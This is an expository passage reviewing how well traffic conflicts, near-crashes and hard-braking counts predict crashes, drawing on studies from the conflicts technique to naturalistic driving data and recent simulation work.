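Traffic engineers have tried to measure the conversion rate since the late 1960s, mostly by sending people to junctions to count near misses and comparing the counts with crash records. Nearly all of these studies compare one place with another. They can show that junctions with more near misses have more crashes, but that is weaker evidence than a fall in crashes after a fall in near misses.

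### What the observers counted

General Motors' research laboratories developed the traffic conflicts technique in 1967. Two observers parked 100 to 300 feet from a junction and watched one approach at a time for 15 minutes, one counting vehicles and the other counting conflicts. According to Glennon and Thorson's *Evaluation of the Traffic Conflicts Technique* (1975), a conflict was any evasive action (recognised by brake lights or a forced lane change) or any traffic violation, even one with no other vehicle nearby. More than 20 written criteria covered particular cases.

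Observers could apply this rule without judging danger, but it picked up a lot of ordinary driving. It counted a conflict whenever a driver touched the brakes because the car in front was slowing to turn right. In *Traffic Conflict Analysis, a Road Safety Research Technique*, a review for the Dutch road safety institute SWOV, Oppe (1977) arranged the possible definitions of a conflict on a scale from crash through near miss, serious conflict, conflict and encounter to mere presence. He argued that researchers who use the widest definitions are practically studying traffic density.

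Later versions were therefore meant to pick out the serious conflicts. *In search of surrogate safety indicators for vulnerable road users* (Johnsson and colleagues, 2018) describes the main national techniques, and Oppe gives the early Swedish limits. The American threshold in the table comes from the Federal Highway Administration's *Relationships Between Traffic Conflicts and Accidents* (1985), a study by Migletz, Glauz and Bauer of junctions around Kansas City. Other American work did not distinguish mild from severe conflicts.

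| Technique | What makes a conflict serious |
|---|---|
| American | Time to collision (TTC) below 1.5 s |
| Swedish | At first, less than 1 m between the road users; then a limit of 1.5 s; later, a combination of speed and the TTC at the moment evasive action starts |
| Dutch | Lowest TTC below 1.5 s or post-encroachment time (PET) below 1 s, together with an observer's rating of the likely injury |
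| Canadian | A score for the lowest TTC (below 2, 1.6 or 1 s) added to an observer's score for the risk of collision (low, moderate or high) |
| British | Braking, swerving or stopping so abruptly that the driver had no time for a controlled manoeuvre |

The Swedish technique accounts for speed because a fixed TTC threshold leaves a slow car ample room to stop but a fast car too little, as in the example of the car and the wall.

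The Dutch, Canadian and British techniques rely partly or wholly on human judgement, but this seems to work reasonably well. In a calibration exercise in Malmö, teams using different national techniques largely agreed on which events were conflicts.

Each of these definitions can miss dangerous events. Johnsson and colleagues give the example of a car that brakes hard in front of a pedestrian, who waits a few seconds before walking on. The long PET suggests a mild event, although the situation was severe. Two road users may also pass within centimetres of each other without either noticing. Neither brakes, so an observer watching for evasive action records nothing.

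### A significant correlation and a useful one

Johnsson and colleagues narrowed 2,445 search results to 239 documents about on-site observation, excluding simulations and recordings made inside vehicles. They found five attempts to validate TTC-based measures against crashes, eight for PET and 16 for the national techniques. Almost all reported a significant correlation between conflicts and crashes. The notable exception was Lord (1996), who found no correlation for PET in a study of pedestrians and dropped the measure. The reviewers found no validation of measures based on how hard a driver brakes. Few studies analysed pedestrians separately, and none concentrated on cyclists.

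The reviewers could not say which measure was best, because the studies differed too much in method, number of sites and hours of observation. They also could not obtain 177 documents that looked relevant.

In a large study, even a weak correlation between near misses and crashes can be statistically significant. William Baker of the Federal Highway Administration led the analysis of one of the largest early studies, which covered 392 junctions in Washington, Ohio and Virginia. With that many junctions, a correlation of 0.10 is significant at the 5% level, although it accounts for only 1% of the variation in crashes. Baker found a correlation of 0.46, which accounts for 21%.

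Oppe applied a stricter standard. He argued that conflict counts are supposed to replace crash counts, so the correlation between them should be judged by how close it is to 1. By that standard, he found no substantial relation between crashes and conflicts in general. Three of the main studies he reviewed, including Baker's, had correlations between 0.45 and 0.48. In a study of 922 locations in Ohio, conflict counts and several measures of traffic together explained less than 30% of the variation in crashes.

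Counts of serious conflicts correlated more strongly with crashes. Brian Spicer, at Britain's Transport and Road Research Laboratory, graded conflicts from 1 (precautionary braking) to 5 (a collision) and counted only grades 3 and above. Oppe reports that these counts had a rank correlation of 0.93 with crashes, which compares only the order of the locations, not the size of the differences between them. Campbell and King found no correlation at first, but found one of 0.80 after they removed rear-end conflicts, the mildest kind.

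Each of those two results is based on six pairs of numbers. Spicer also compared six British junctions and found that the number of serious conflicts in ten hours roughly equalled the number of injury crashes in three years. Glennon and Thorson thought the fit was too good to believe, given how much the grading depended on the observer and how much the junctions differed.

So Oppe and the later reviewers disagree less than their summaries suggest. The correlation between conflicts and crashes is rarely zero, but for conflicts of every kind it is too weak for one count to substitute for the other.

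Part of the weakness comes from the crash records. *The Swedish Traffic Conflict Technique* (2018), a manual for observers, explains that the number of crashes at a place varies from year to year even when the traffic stays the same. Engineers want to know the expected number, which is the long-run average under unchanged conditions, and the recorded number measures it only indirectly. At 240 junctions in Washington State, the correlation between one year's crashes and another's was only 0.62 to 0.69. Oppe concluded that conflicts were unlikely to correlate much better than 0.65 with a single year's crashes, or 0.85 with three years' crashes. A correlation of 0.45 with a single year's crashes is therefore respectable, since the most one could expect is about 0.65.

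### Predicting next year's crashes in Kansas City

Migletz, Glauz and Bauer avoided the problem by comparing how well conflicts and past crashes predict future crashes. In the summer of 1982 they had observers count conflicts at 46 junctions for four weekdays each, from 7 a.m. to 6 p.m. They also collected three years of police crash reports, which covered 1,292 crashes. Only 319 of these fit one of their 12 types of conflict and happened on a dry road, on days and at hours corresponding to the counts.

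The proportion of conflicts that led to a crash varied greatly by type. At busy American junctions with signals, it was about 1.4 in a million for conflicts between vehicles travelling in the same direction and 671 in a million for conflicts involving a vehicle turning left across oncoming traffic. Same-direction conflicts were far more common, at about 990 a day per junction against 22 for left turns. Left turns made up 2% of these conflicts but 73 of the 85 crashes.

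A budget for the total would mostly limit same-direction conflicts, which account for few of the crashes. Halving them would cut the total by 49%, but at these rates it would cut crashes by only about 7%. This is the rising conversion rate again, this time in real data, and it occurs without any single conflict becoming more dangerous.

Another type of crash had almost no matching near misses. At a junction with signals, a vehicle can meet crossing traffic only if someone runs a red light. Observers would have had to watch a junction for about a week to see one conflict with a vehicle crossing from the right. Yet collisions with vehicles driving straight across from either side made up 89 of the 244 matching crashes at these junctions. Migletz and colleagues left this type out of their predictions because the conflicts were too rare to be a practical surrogate. These conflicts were the hardest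 to observe even though they were the most dangerous, with very roughly 1 in 100 estimated to lead to a crash.

For the test, they picked eight junctions at random, calculated conversion rates from the others, and predicted the crashes at the eight in 1982. The predictions from conflict counts totaled 18.2 crashes, and those from the previous three years of crashes totaled 19.6. The actual total was 20.

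The predicted total was close to the actual total, but the predictions for single junctions had large errors. At two neighbouring junctions, the conflict counts predicted 3.9 and 6.5 left-turn crashes, and the actual numbers were 9 and 2. These errors largely cancelled in the total. Across 16 combinations of junction and conflict type, past crashes gave the closer prediction nine times and conflicts six times, with one tie. That difference could easily be due to chance, so the study suggests that four days of counting conflicts predicts crashes about as well as three years of crash records, for the types of crash that have countable conflicts.

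### How much of the correlation is traffic

Busy junctions have more conflicts and more crashes, so the two would be correlated even if conflicts were no guide to danger. *Physical models of traffic safety at crossings* (2023) uses a simple model of two crossing streams, in which the number of conflicts is proportional to the product of the two flows. If both flows double, conflicts quadruple, even if drivers are as careful as before.

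In Washington State, engineers sorted 240 junctions into five groups by conflicts per hour. The group with the most conflicts averaged 23.4 crashes in three years, and the group with the fewest averaged 6.3. Glennon and Thorson objected that ranking junctions by traffic counts would work just as well, and that busy junctions naturally rank highest.

Glennon and Thorson then examined raw data from Baker's study for 94 T-junctions without signals. Baker had reported a correlation of 0.84 between conflicts and crashes. They recalculated it as 0.59, and it fell to 0.35 after they allowed for traffic volume. Conflicts accounted for about 12% of the variation in crashes that traffic volume did not explain.

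Data from Canada were less favourable still. Cooper studied 59 junctions without signals in four cities, and Glennon and Thorson reproduce his correlations:

| Pair of measures | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Crashes and conflicts | 0.45 |
| Crashes and traffic volume | 0.67 |
| Conflicts and traffic volume | 0.57 |
| Crashes per vehicle and conflicts per vehicle | −0.08 |

Calculated from the first three figures, the correlation between crashes and conflicts is only about 0.12 when traffic volume is held constant. Cooper concluded that counting conflicts was not an efficient or practical way to predict crashes, though he thought it could help to find the dangerous part of a particular junction. In Kansas City too, traffic volume was significantly correlated with crashes in five of the eight combinations of conflict type and junction class, while conflicts were significantly correlated with crashes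 in only three.

By contrast, Lightburn's thesis *The development of the Traffic Conflicts Technique* (1984) found a rank correlation of 0.79 between conflicts per vehicle and crashes per vehicle at eight T-junctions. Dividing by the number of vehicles removes the simplest effect of traffic, so this is better evidence than a raw correlation. But with eight junctions, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. Lightburn also excluded rear-end conflicts, as Campbell and King had done, because they were numerous and led to few reported injuries.

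Counting serious conflicts may therefore help predict crashes better than a traffic count alone, while counting mild ones adds little. But the studies that favour serious conflicts each covered six or eight sites, whereas the discouraging results for all conflicts come from dozens or hundreds.

Adjusting for traffic volume can also remove too much. Extra traffic causes some crashes by causing conflicts, and the adjustment removes that part of the correlation too. An engineer who only wants to find the junctions with the most crashes may not care about the adjustment. It matters more for a merging car, which has to join whatever traffic is there. Training changes how many breaches the car has in given traffic, so the relevant correlation is the one at constant volume, which is weaker than the unadjusted correlation in the larger samples.

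### Judging a surrogate by the error in its answer

Migletz and colleagues called correlation the wrong way to judge a surrogate. Ezra Hauer, who advised them, and Per Gårder instead judged a conflict technique by the variance of its estimate of expected crashes. A technique with a smaller variance is more valid. The same measure can be used to compare one technique with another, or conflicts with crash records.

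The estimate of expected crashes is A = C × r, where C is the number of conflicts and r the conversion rate. If the errors in C and r are independent, the variance is

Var(A) = r² × Var(C) + C² × Var(r) + Var(C) × Var(r).

Dividing everything by (C × r)² turns each term into a relative variance, the square of the percentage error. If conflicts occur at random, a count of N has a relative variance of 1/N. The last term is the product of two relative variances and is small when either of them is, which leaves

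(relative error of A)² ≈ 1/N + (relative error of r)².

A count of 400 conflicts has a relative variance of 1/400, or 0.0025, which is an error of 5%. If the rate for converting conflicts to crashes is uncertain by 50%, its relative variance is 0.25. The two variances add up to 0.2525, and the square root of that gives an error of just over 50% in the predicted number of crashes. Counting 40,000 conflicts instead would reduce the counting error to 0.5%, but the prediction would still be uncertain by about 50%.

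Counting four crashes would also give an error of 50%, since the squared error is 1/4. With that conversion rate, 400 conflicts, or even 40,000, estimate the crash rate about as well as four crashes do. Conflicts are still useful at a quiet junction with one crash every two years, where four crashes take eight years to record, but they are nearly useless at a junction with 20 crashes a year.

Hauer had reached a similar conclusion in 1975. He recommended using conflicts at places with fewer than three or four crashes a year, or with a very short crash history. Glennon and Thorson, and also Oppe, objected that he had assumed conflicts and crashes were reliably related in the same way at every site. If the number of crashes per conflict differs from site to site, the average is wrong at most sites, even if it is known precisely.

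The counting error is also larger than 1/N in practice. Glennon and Thorson had observers count conflicts at commercial driveways for five hours on each of five days. The daily counts averaged about 143 and had a standard deviation of 23, compared with the 12 expected if conflicts had occurred at random.

In Kansas City, the conversion rate varied widely between junctions of the same class, with a standard deviation of 62% to 212% of the mean. Some of that variation is chance. The 12 busy junctions with signals had 12 same-direction crashes in three years, an average of one each, and random counts with an average of 1 have a standard deviation of 100% of the mean. The spread in the conversion rate was 105%, so these junctions may not have differed. But the same junctions had 73 left-turn crashes, for which chance in the crash counts would give a spread of about 40%, and the actual spread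 was 149%. The junction with the most left-turn crashes, 25 in three years, had no separate lane for turning left.

These differences weaken the study's finding that conflicts were as precise as crash records. To calculate the error in r, Migletz and colleagues divided the variance between junctions by the number of junctions. That gives the error in the average rate for the class, but not how far a particular junction may be from that average. In their worked example, a same-direction prediction for one busy junction, the error is 44%. If all the variation between junctions were real, the error would be nearly 130%. Part of that variation is luck, so the true error is between the two figures.

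Engineers can combine evidence from conflicts and past crashes. Migletz and colleagues did this by weighting each estimate by 1 divided by its variance. At one junction, the estimate was 0.67 left-turn crashes a year from conflicts and 1.33 from past crashes. The combined estimate was 1.03, with a variance of 0.19, about half that of either estimate alone.

### Estimating crashes without crash records

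All these methods need crash data to find the conversion rate. With extreme value theory, a branch of statistics about events rarer than any in the data, an analyst can estimate that rate from near misses alone. If very close calls become steadily rarer as the margin shrinks, the analyst can fit a curve to them and extend it to a margin of zero, which is a crash.

The most common version works as follows.

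1. The analyst chooses a TTC threshold u, such as 1.5 seconds, and keeps the conflicts whose lowest TTC is below it.
2. For each one, the analyst calculates how far it went past the threshold: y = u − lowest TTC. A conflict that came within 0.9 seconds of a crash has y = 0.6.
3. The analyst fits a generalised Pareto distribution to these depths. It gives the probability that a conflict goes deeper than y as

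P(depth > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

4. A crash is a conflict in which the TTC reaches zero, so its depth is u. The conversion rate is therefore (1 + ξu/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The scale σ describes the typical depth of a conflict, and the shape ξ describes how quickly conflicts become rarer with depth. If ξ is negative, as it usually is for TTC in the study described below, no conflict can be deeper than σ/|ξ|. The table shows the conversion rate for u = 1.5 seconds, σ = 0.3 and three values of ξ.

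| Shape ξ | Greatest possible depth | Crashes per conflict | Conflicts below 0.75 s, out of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | 3.0 s | 1 in 1,000 | 23 |
| −0.15 | 2.0 s | 1 in 10,000 | 17 |
| −0.20 | 1.5 s | never | 13 |

In the first row, ξu/σ is −0.5, so the conversion rate is 0.5 to the power of 10, or 1 in 1,024. In the last row, ξu/σ is −1, so the conversion rate is zero.

The three curves are hard to choose between because they predict similar numbers of close calls (last column), though very different numbers of crashes. Random variation could easily turn 17 close calls into 13 or 23. The standard error of a fitted shape is roughly (1 + ξ)/√N, which is 0.04 for 400 conflicts, so an analyst whose best estimate was −0.15 could not rule out either of the other values. Extreme value theory removes the need for crash records, but the uncertainty about the conversion rate remains, as uncertainty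 about the shape.

The method also assumes that crashes are the most extreme conflicts and follow the same curve as the rest. If most crashes happen to drivers who never saw the other vehicle, crashes may follow a different curve, and we could learn little about them from conflicts in which someone braked in time. Oppe had already suggested that crashes may come from conflicts in which nobody reacts.

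Johnsson and colleagues found only two studies that checked whether crashes and conflicts unfold alike. In a Dutch study from 2007, van der Horst and colleagues filmed four locations for 22 months to capture crashes and compared these with conflicts from 24 hours of observation. Hydén (1987) compared Swedish conflicts with reconstructed crashes, using the speed and time to collision at the start of evasive action. Both studies found significant similarities.

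Songchitruksa and Tarko (2006) tested an early version of the extreme value method on PET by comparing its expected number of crashes with the number from crash history. According to Johnsson and colleagues, this study and two later ones were mainly about developing the method, and all three called for more research before anyone relied on the results.

### Simulated conflicts

Engineers also count conflicts in traffic simulations, because they cannot film a junction that has not been built. The Federal Highway Administration developed the Surrogate Safety Assessment Model (SSAM) software to do this. To test it, engineers simulated the morning rush at 83 junctions in British Columbia and compared the conflicts with crash records. An earlier report from the agency argued for a lower standard, under which simulated conflicts need not match the number of real crashes or conflicts as long as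 they rank junction designs in the same order as measurements on real roads.

Even the order depends on simulated drivers getting into dangerous situations the way people do. Most simulators use simple rules that engineers wrote to reproduce the flow of traffic, and these rules keep vehicles a safe distance apart. In *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026) compared a standard set of rules with a driver model trained on more than 1,000 hours of real traffic in 19 countries. They simulated an hour of morning traffic at five Leeds junctions with traffic lights, five times with each model. They then used extreme value theory to predict crashes from the simulated conflicts, and compared the predictions with police records for 2021 to 2023.

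The rule-based drivers' predictions were either zero or statistically invalid. Liu and colleagues had deliberately left the rules at their default settings, because nobody could adjust them to a junction before it was built. Earlier researchers, who adjusted the rules to traffic at the junctions they studied, had more success.

The learned model did much better. Liu and colleagues fitted a curve to each simulated hour and averaged the five predictions, which put the predicted crash rates for all five junctions within the 95% confidence intervals for the real ones. Fitting a single curve to all five hours combined did so for three junctions.

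These intervals are very wide because the five junctions had only 17 crashes in total over three years. For a junction with three crashes, the interval runs from 0.21 to 2.92 crashes a year. A guess of 1.5 crashes a year for every junction would also have scored five out of five. The model was better than that guess in one respect, because it correctly gave its highest prediction to the junction with the most crashes.

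The predictions also depended heavily on the fitting method. At one junction that had one crash a year, the separate fits predicted 1.79 on average and the single fit predicted 0.01, using the same simulated conflicts. The fitted shape at that junction ranged from −0.53 to −0.29 across simulated hours, and small differences in shape produce large differences in predicted crashes.

The last step of the calculation is also doubtful. Liu and colleagues calculate crashes per year by multiplying the probability that a conflict becomes a crash by the number of observation periods in a year. That would be correct if they had kept only the closest conflict in each period, but they kept every conflict beyond the threshold. The formula should therefore also include the number of conflicts per period, which would raise the predictions. The comparison between the two driver models still holds, but the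 match with the real number of crashes is less impressive than it looks.

The learned drivers also crashed into one another during the simulations, so crashes could be counted directly, but the count was useless. It implied 1,752 crashes a year at a junction where the real figure was 0.67, 47,304 at one where it was 2.67, and none at others. A car trained among these drivers would encounter fairly realistic near misses but very unrealistic crashes, which is a practical reason to prefer a margin constraint in such a simulator.

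Liu and colleagues think the training data explain the difference. The model learned from recordings of real traffic, which contain many near misses and hardly any crashes, so it had almost no examples of people failing to get out of trouble.

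## In-vehicle recordings: are near-crashes the same kind of event as crashes?

Roadside observers rarely see a crash, and they cannot see what the driver was doing just before it. Recorders inside cars capture both crashes and near-crashes by the same drivers over the same months. These studies define a near-crash as an event in which someone avoided a crash only by a rapid evasive manoeuvre. A driver or an agent with fewer near-crashes should crash less if crashes are just near-crashes in which the manoeuvre failed, but the link is weaker if in most crashes the driver never reacted.

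### A year in 100 cars

For the 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study, the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute fitted 100 cars around Washington, D.C., with cameras, radar and motion sensors, and recorded about 240 drivers for a year. Nobody could watch all the video, so software picked out moments of hard braking, sharp swerving or short time to collision (TTC). Staff checked more than 110,000 of these moments and found 761 near-crashes and 69 crashes with complete data.

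A near-crash had to involve steering, braking or accelerating close to the vehicle's limits. A crash was any contact that measurably transferred energy. More than half of the 69 crashes (36) were light knocks or tyre strikes that nobody reported to the police. The police had reports of only 12, and 5 involved an injury or an airbag deployment.

*Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes* (Guo, Klauer and colleagues, 2010) proposed two tests for a good surrogate. Near-crashes should have the same or similar causes as crashes, and the frequencies of the two should be strongly associated across different settings, ideally in a constant ratio.

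The researchers could not observe causes directly, so they compared the conditions surrounding crashes and near-crashes. The average crash involved 2.04 of six possible contributing factors, such as distraction, weather and poor visibility, and the average near-crash involved 2.14. No factor appeared only in crashes. The only significant difference was in conflicts with a vehicle ahead, where crashes averaged 2.93 factors and near-crashes 2.27.

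### Is the ratio constant?

Drivers with more near-crashes also had more crashes. In a regression covering 234 drivers, each additional near-crash was associated with a 23% increase in expected crashes. The regression predicts 0.10 crashes during the study for a driver with no near-crashes and 0.81 for a driver with ten.

However, the regression has no term for distance driven. More than half of the drivers were relatives and friends who occasionally borrowed a car, and they would have had few crashes or near-crashes because they drove so little. Some of the 1.23 therefore probably reflects differences in distance driven, just as traffic volume explains part of the correlation at junctions.

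The ratio of crashes to near-crashes did not differ significantly by age, gender, lighting or weather. It did differ by traffic density, road alignment and road surface, as these examples from Guo and colleagues' data show:

| Condition | Crashes | Near-crashes | Near-crashes per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-flowing traffic | 41 | 244 | 6 |
| Steady traffic with less room to manoeuvre | 7 | 191 | 27 |
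| Dry road | 51 | 654 | 13 |
| Wet road | 13 | 98 | 8 |
| Snowy road | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Straight, level road | 52 | 638 | 12 |
| Curve on a slope | 3 | 7 | 2 |

Guo and colleagues suggest that more mistakes end in a crash in bad conditions because there is less room for them. They still call the relationship between crashes and near-crashes strong, because a straight line fitted across the road surfaces has an R² of 0.99. The R² is that high, even though the ratio of near-crashes to crashes varies from 13 to 1, mostly because people drove so much on dry roads, which had by far the most events of both kinds.

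With only 69 crashes, the tests could also have missed large differences. Drivers over 60 had 35 near-crashes and a single crash, which says little about their ratio. A much larger American study, the Second Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP2), recorded more than 3,000 drivers. Seacrist, Douglas and colleagues (2020), in *Near crash characteristics among risky drivers using the SHRP2 naturalistic driving study*, used its data to calculate rates for events in which the driver was at fault:

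| Age | Near-crashes per million miles | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 16–19 | 185.2 | 23.5 |
| 20–24 | 156.8 | 17.9 |
| 35–54 | 103.2 | 3.9 |
| 70 and over | 73.0 | 23.1 |

The oldest drivers crashed about six times as often as middle-aged drivers and about as often as teenagers, but near-crash rates alone would rank them as the safest group. They had roughly 3 near-crashes per crash, compared with about 25 for the middle-aged. The ratio of near-crashes to crashes therefore depends heavily on the driver's age.

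### What happens when crashes and near-crashes are pooled

Researchers often add near-crashes to crashes to get enough events for statistical analysis. Guo and colleagues tested how this affects odds ratios. An odds ratio compares the odds that a factor, such as drowsiness, is present in a crash with the odds that it is present in ordinary driving. Their sample of ordinary driving was about 17,000 random six-second clips.

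| Factor | Odds ratio, crashes only | Odds ratio, pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Drowsiness | 7.12 | 4.32 |
| Complex distraction, such as dialling or reading | 5.58 | 4.29 |
| Road not dry | 3.11 | 1.56 |
| Bad weather | 1.79 | 1.12 |
| Not daylight | 1.40 | 1.21 |

Pooling lowered every estimate. The reason follows from the arithmetic. If there are k₁ near-crashes per crash when the factor is present and k₀ when it is absent, then

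pooled odds ratio = crash-only odds ratio × (1 + k₁) ÷ (1 + k₀).

When the two ratios are equal, the fraction is 1 and pooling does not change the estimate. There were 5.9 near-crashes per crash on roads that were not dry, and 12.8 on dry roads. The fraction is 6.9 ÷ 13.8, or 0.5, so pooling halves the estimated danger of roads that were not dry.

More data does not correct this error. Pooling near-crashes with crashes narrowed the 95% confidence interval for a road that was not dry from 1.81–5.33 to 1.28–1.90, which excludes the crash-only estimate of 3.11.

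Pooling near-crashes with crashes can exaggerate how dangerous a factor is. Guo and colleagues conclude that pooled estimates are conservative, so any factor they identify is at least as dangerous as it looks, and that holds for the five factors they tested. But in their counts for traffic density, steady traffic had 27 near-crashes per crash and free-flowing traffic had 6. Pooling would therefore make steady traffic look about four times as dangerous, relative to free-flowing traffic, as crashes alone suggest. An agent penalised equally for every near-crash would have a similarly exaggerated reason to avoid traffic.

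### Drivers who never reacted

The largest difference between the two kinds of event was in what drivers did at the last moment.

| Type of conflict | Driver reacted, crashes | Driver reacted, near-crashes |
|---|---|---|
| All | 45 of 68 (66%) | 723 of 760 (95%) |
| With a vehicle ahead | 5 of 14 (36%) | 377 of 377 (100%) |
| With a vehicle behind | 5 of 12 (42%) | 49 of 70 (70%) |
| Single vehicle | 20 of 22 (91%) | 47 of 48 (98%) |

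The results in the near-crash column largely follow from the definition. An event counted as a near-crash only if somebody made a rapid evasive manoeuvre, and when a car is closing on the one in front, this is nearly always the driver behind. The figure of 377 out of 377 is therefore unsurprising. If a driver looked away for three seconds and the car ahead happened to speed up, nobody had to make a manoeuvre, so the event was not counted. The 37 near-crashes without a reaction are possible because another road user could make the manoeuvre, and 21 of them involved a vehicle approaching from behind.

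The crash column is a real finding because a crash counts as one whether or not the driver reacted. Of the 14 drivers who hit a vehicle ahead, 9 did not react at all, though with so few crashes the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 87%. The overall figure of 34% without a reaction is harder to interpret because it includes drivers who were hit from behind.

These 9 crashes are harm without warning if the safety margin is measured by counting hard braking and swerving, because neither occurred beforehand. A time-to-collision monitor would have recorded a breach before most of them, though perhaps only just before impact. But near-crash records contain almost no cases where the same lapse ended safely, so they can't be used to estimate how often it ends in a crash.

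Seacrist and colleagues found the same pattern in SHRP2, where the odds of an evasive manoeuvre were 61 times higher in near-crashes than in crashes. They caution that the whole difference may arise because an event must include an evasive manoeuvre to count as a near-crash. They therefore also compared 23 crashes and 853 near-crashes in which the driver had been doing something else and then took evasive action. The drivers who crashed had braked with less time left. Since every driver in this comparison took evasive action, that requirement can't explain the difference in timing, which suggests that some crashes are near-crashes in which the driver reacted too late.

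Guo and colleagues argue that the missing driver reactions do not count against near-crashes as a surrogate. They define "cause" as whatever creates the dangerous situation, such as drowsiness or ice, and the driver's last response comes after that. Their argument is reasonable for a researcher who wants to know whether ice is dangerous, but it does not work for a learning agent, because training changes the agent's reactions as well as the situations it gets into.

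### Knipling's critique

Ronald Knipling, a truck-safety researcher, rejects most of this use of near-crashes. He argues in *Naturalistic Driving Events* that crashes are defined by their consequences, while near-crashes and other "safety-critical events" are manoeuvres that researchers chose and mixed together. Nothing ensures that the mixture resembles the crashes that hurt people. In one set of American truck data, crashes with injuries or deaths made up 11% of police-reported crashes but accounted for 80–90% of the harm.

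He used the 100-Car data to show how different the two mixtures are. The distributions of the 54 precipitating factors, the actions or events that started each sequence, had a correlation of only 0.18 between crashes and near-crashes. Weather conditions had almost the same distribution in both, with a correlation of 0.99. Single-vehicle events, including hitting objects and parked cars, made up 54% of crashes and 7.8% of near-crashes.

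Some precipitating factors led to many near-crashes but no crashes. More than 150 near-crashes, at least a fifth of the total, began with a vehicle ahead that was slow or slowing down, but no crashes began that way. When the vehicle ahead had stopped, there were 131 near-crashes and 15 crashes. An agent could remove every near-crash with a slow or slowing vehicle ahead from its record without preventing any crash of the kinds in this study.

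The figure for single-vehicle events is weaker support for Knipling's conclusion than it looks. Of those 37 crashes, 25 were light contacts such as tyre strikes. Among the 12 crashes reported to the police, only 2 were single-vehicle events and 8 were rear-end collisions. Rear-end conflicts also made up 59% of near-crashes, so the more serious crashes resembled near-crashes more closely than the trivial ones did. This is some evidence against Knipling's conclusion, though 12 crashes are too few to settle the question.

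His truck data are a better test, because they compare safety-critical events with a separate national investigation of injury and fatal crashes. Truck drivers made no avoidance manoeuvre in 1.5% of the events and 43.8% of the serious crashes. In some of those crashes, the truck driver had no chance to react, since the truck was not at fault in 45% of them. A truck driver asleep at the wheel was the main reason for 1 of 915 safety-critical events (0.1%) but 3.8% of serious crashes, a difference that is harder to explain away.

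Fatigue even appeared to make drivers safer. In a study of 3,270 truck events that Knipling cites, safety-critical events were 1.9 times as likely when observers rated the driver as less fatigued. Another study found the fewest events before dawn, when crashes caused by sleeping drivers are most common. This may be partly because drivers have fewer vehicles to brake for at night. Knipling argues that the pattern arises because the events require an alert driver. In the 100-Car data, by contrast, drowsiness raised the odds of a near-crash about fourfold, so the direction of the bias differs between datasets.

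Guo and colleagues had already answered part of this critique in 2010. They agreed that crashes and near-crashes are different types of event, but argued that near-crashes can still be used "for a specific purpose", which in their case was finding risk factors. Knipling quotes this passage and agrees. He accepts, for example, that hard braking might stand in for forward collisions in traffic. But he rejects drawing conclusions about serious crashes in general from a mixed set of events.

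Limiting an agent's near-crashes requires more accurate estimates than finding risk factors does. A researcher can learn that drowsiness is dangerous even from an estimate that is 40% too low, but a designer who relies on a limit needs to know how many crashes will remain once the agent meets it.

### Predicting the crashes from the near-crashes

In *Selection bias in naturalistic driving studies*, Jonasson, Rootzén and Zholud tested whether the 100-Car near-crashes could predict the number of crashes. They used extreme value theory, which fits a curve to close calls and extends it to a margin of zero. The 100-Car study had 384 near-crashes in which the recorded car closed on the one ahead, but only 29 had radar data good enough to find the lowest time to collision (TTC). The curve fitted to those 29 predicted between 0.07 and 0.09 crashes, but 14 had occurred.

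The curve implied a conversion rate of about one crash in 5,000 events, but the actual rate was one in 28. The predicted range is suspiciously narrow for 29 events. So few events can hardly rule out a shape of 0.1 instead of the fitted −0.096. With the other parameters unchanged, a shape of 0.1 would raise the prediction to about 4 crashes, still far below 14.

The likely reason is that the two groups came from different kinds of driving. All but two of the crashes happened in stop-start traffic, while every near-crash with usable radar data happened at higher speed. Jonasson and colleagues call this selection bias and conclude that there is no general answer for all near-crashes. They also found that speed and time spent looking away from the road did not become more extreme as TTC fell. The only hint of a link was with the length of a glance away from the road that was still under way when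 the danger arose.

Researchers can work around the missing reactions by removing the evasive manoeuvre from a near-crash and simulating what would have happened. Olleja, Bärgman and Lübbe (2022), in *Can non-crash naturalistic driving data be an alternative to crash data*, did this with SHRP2 near-crashes by replacing each driver with one who was effectively asleep. They compared the results with reconstructions of real rear-end crashes on German motorways. TTC before impact was similar, but impact speeds differed substantially. The simulated crashes also included far fewer cases in which a fast car caught up with a slow one it had not been following. Differences between American and German traffic may explain some of this. But removing the driver's reaction cannot add fast approaches if the near-crashes contain few of them.

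Matching near-crashes to crashes by place has given only weak evidence that they are the same kind of event. Dozza (2020), in *What is the relation between crashes from crash databases and near crashes*, compared 30 near-crashes by cyclists in Gothenburg with hospital and police records. Four of the 30 (13%) happened in small areas that also had a recorded crash, compared with 8 of 77 randomly chosen moments of cycling (10%). The near-crashes matched slightly more often, as expected, but the difference could easily be chance.

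The most recent re-evaluation sorts near-crashes by severity. The National Surface Transportation Safety Center for Excellence's *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (2026), published through Virginia Tech, rated 2,000 SHRP2 near-crashes and compared them with crashes of four severities and with ordinary driving. McClafferty and Walker (2024) had earlier worked on a way for people to rate near-crash severity from recordings, in *Development of a Naturalistic Observer-Based Rating of Near-Crash Severity*. The 2026 report supports using near-crashes to model moderate and severe events but leaves their validity for extreme crashes to future research, so it does not answer Knipling's objection for the most damaging crashes.

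### Hard braking on 165,000 stretches of road

Cameras and trained reviewers are expensive, so Google tested a cheaper surrogate. Cars connected to its Android Auto system can report how sharply they slow down while the driver is using navigation. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) compared these reports with ten years of police-reported crashes on about 100,000 road segments in California and 65,000 in Virginia. Feng Guo, who led the 100-Car analysis, is a co-author.

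*Hard-braking events as indicators of road segment crash risk* (Arora and Li, 2026) counts an event as hard braking if the car decelerates at more than 3 m/s². That is about half the deceleration that was enough by itself to flag an event in the 100-Car Study, so the count includes much milder braking. Nobody checked each event on video, but the data cover far more roads. Hard braking appeared on 18 times as many road segments as crashes did. The comparison apparently uses one month of braking and monthly crash counts.

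The researchers used a regression that allows for traffic volume, segment length, road type, ramps, lanes and bends. Segments with more hard braking had significantly more crashes in both states. The coefficient on the logarithm of the braking rate was 0.23 in Virginia and 0.02 in California. The size of the effect depends on the base of the logarithm, which the paper does not give:

| Increase in crash rate when hard braking doubles | Virginia | California |
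|---|---|---|
| Natural logarithm | 17% | 1.4% |
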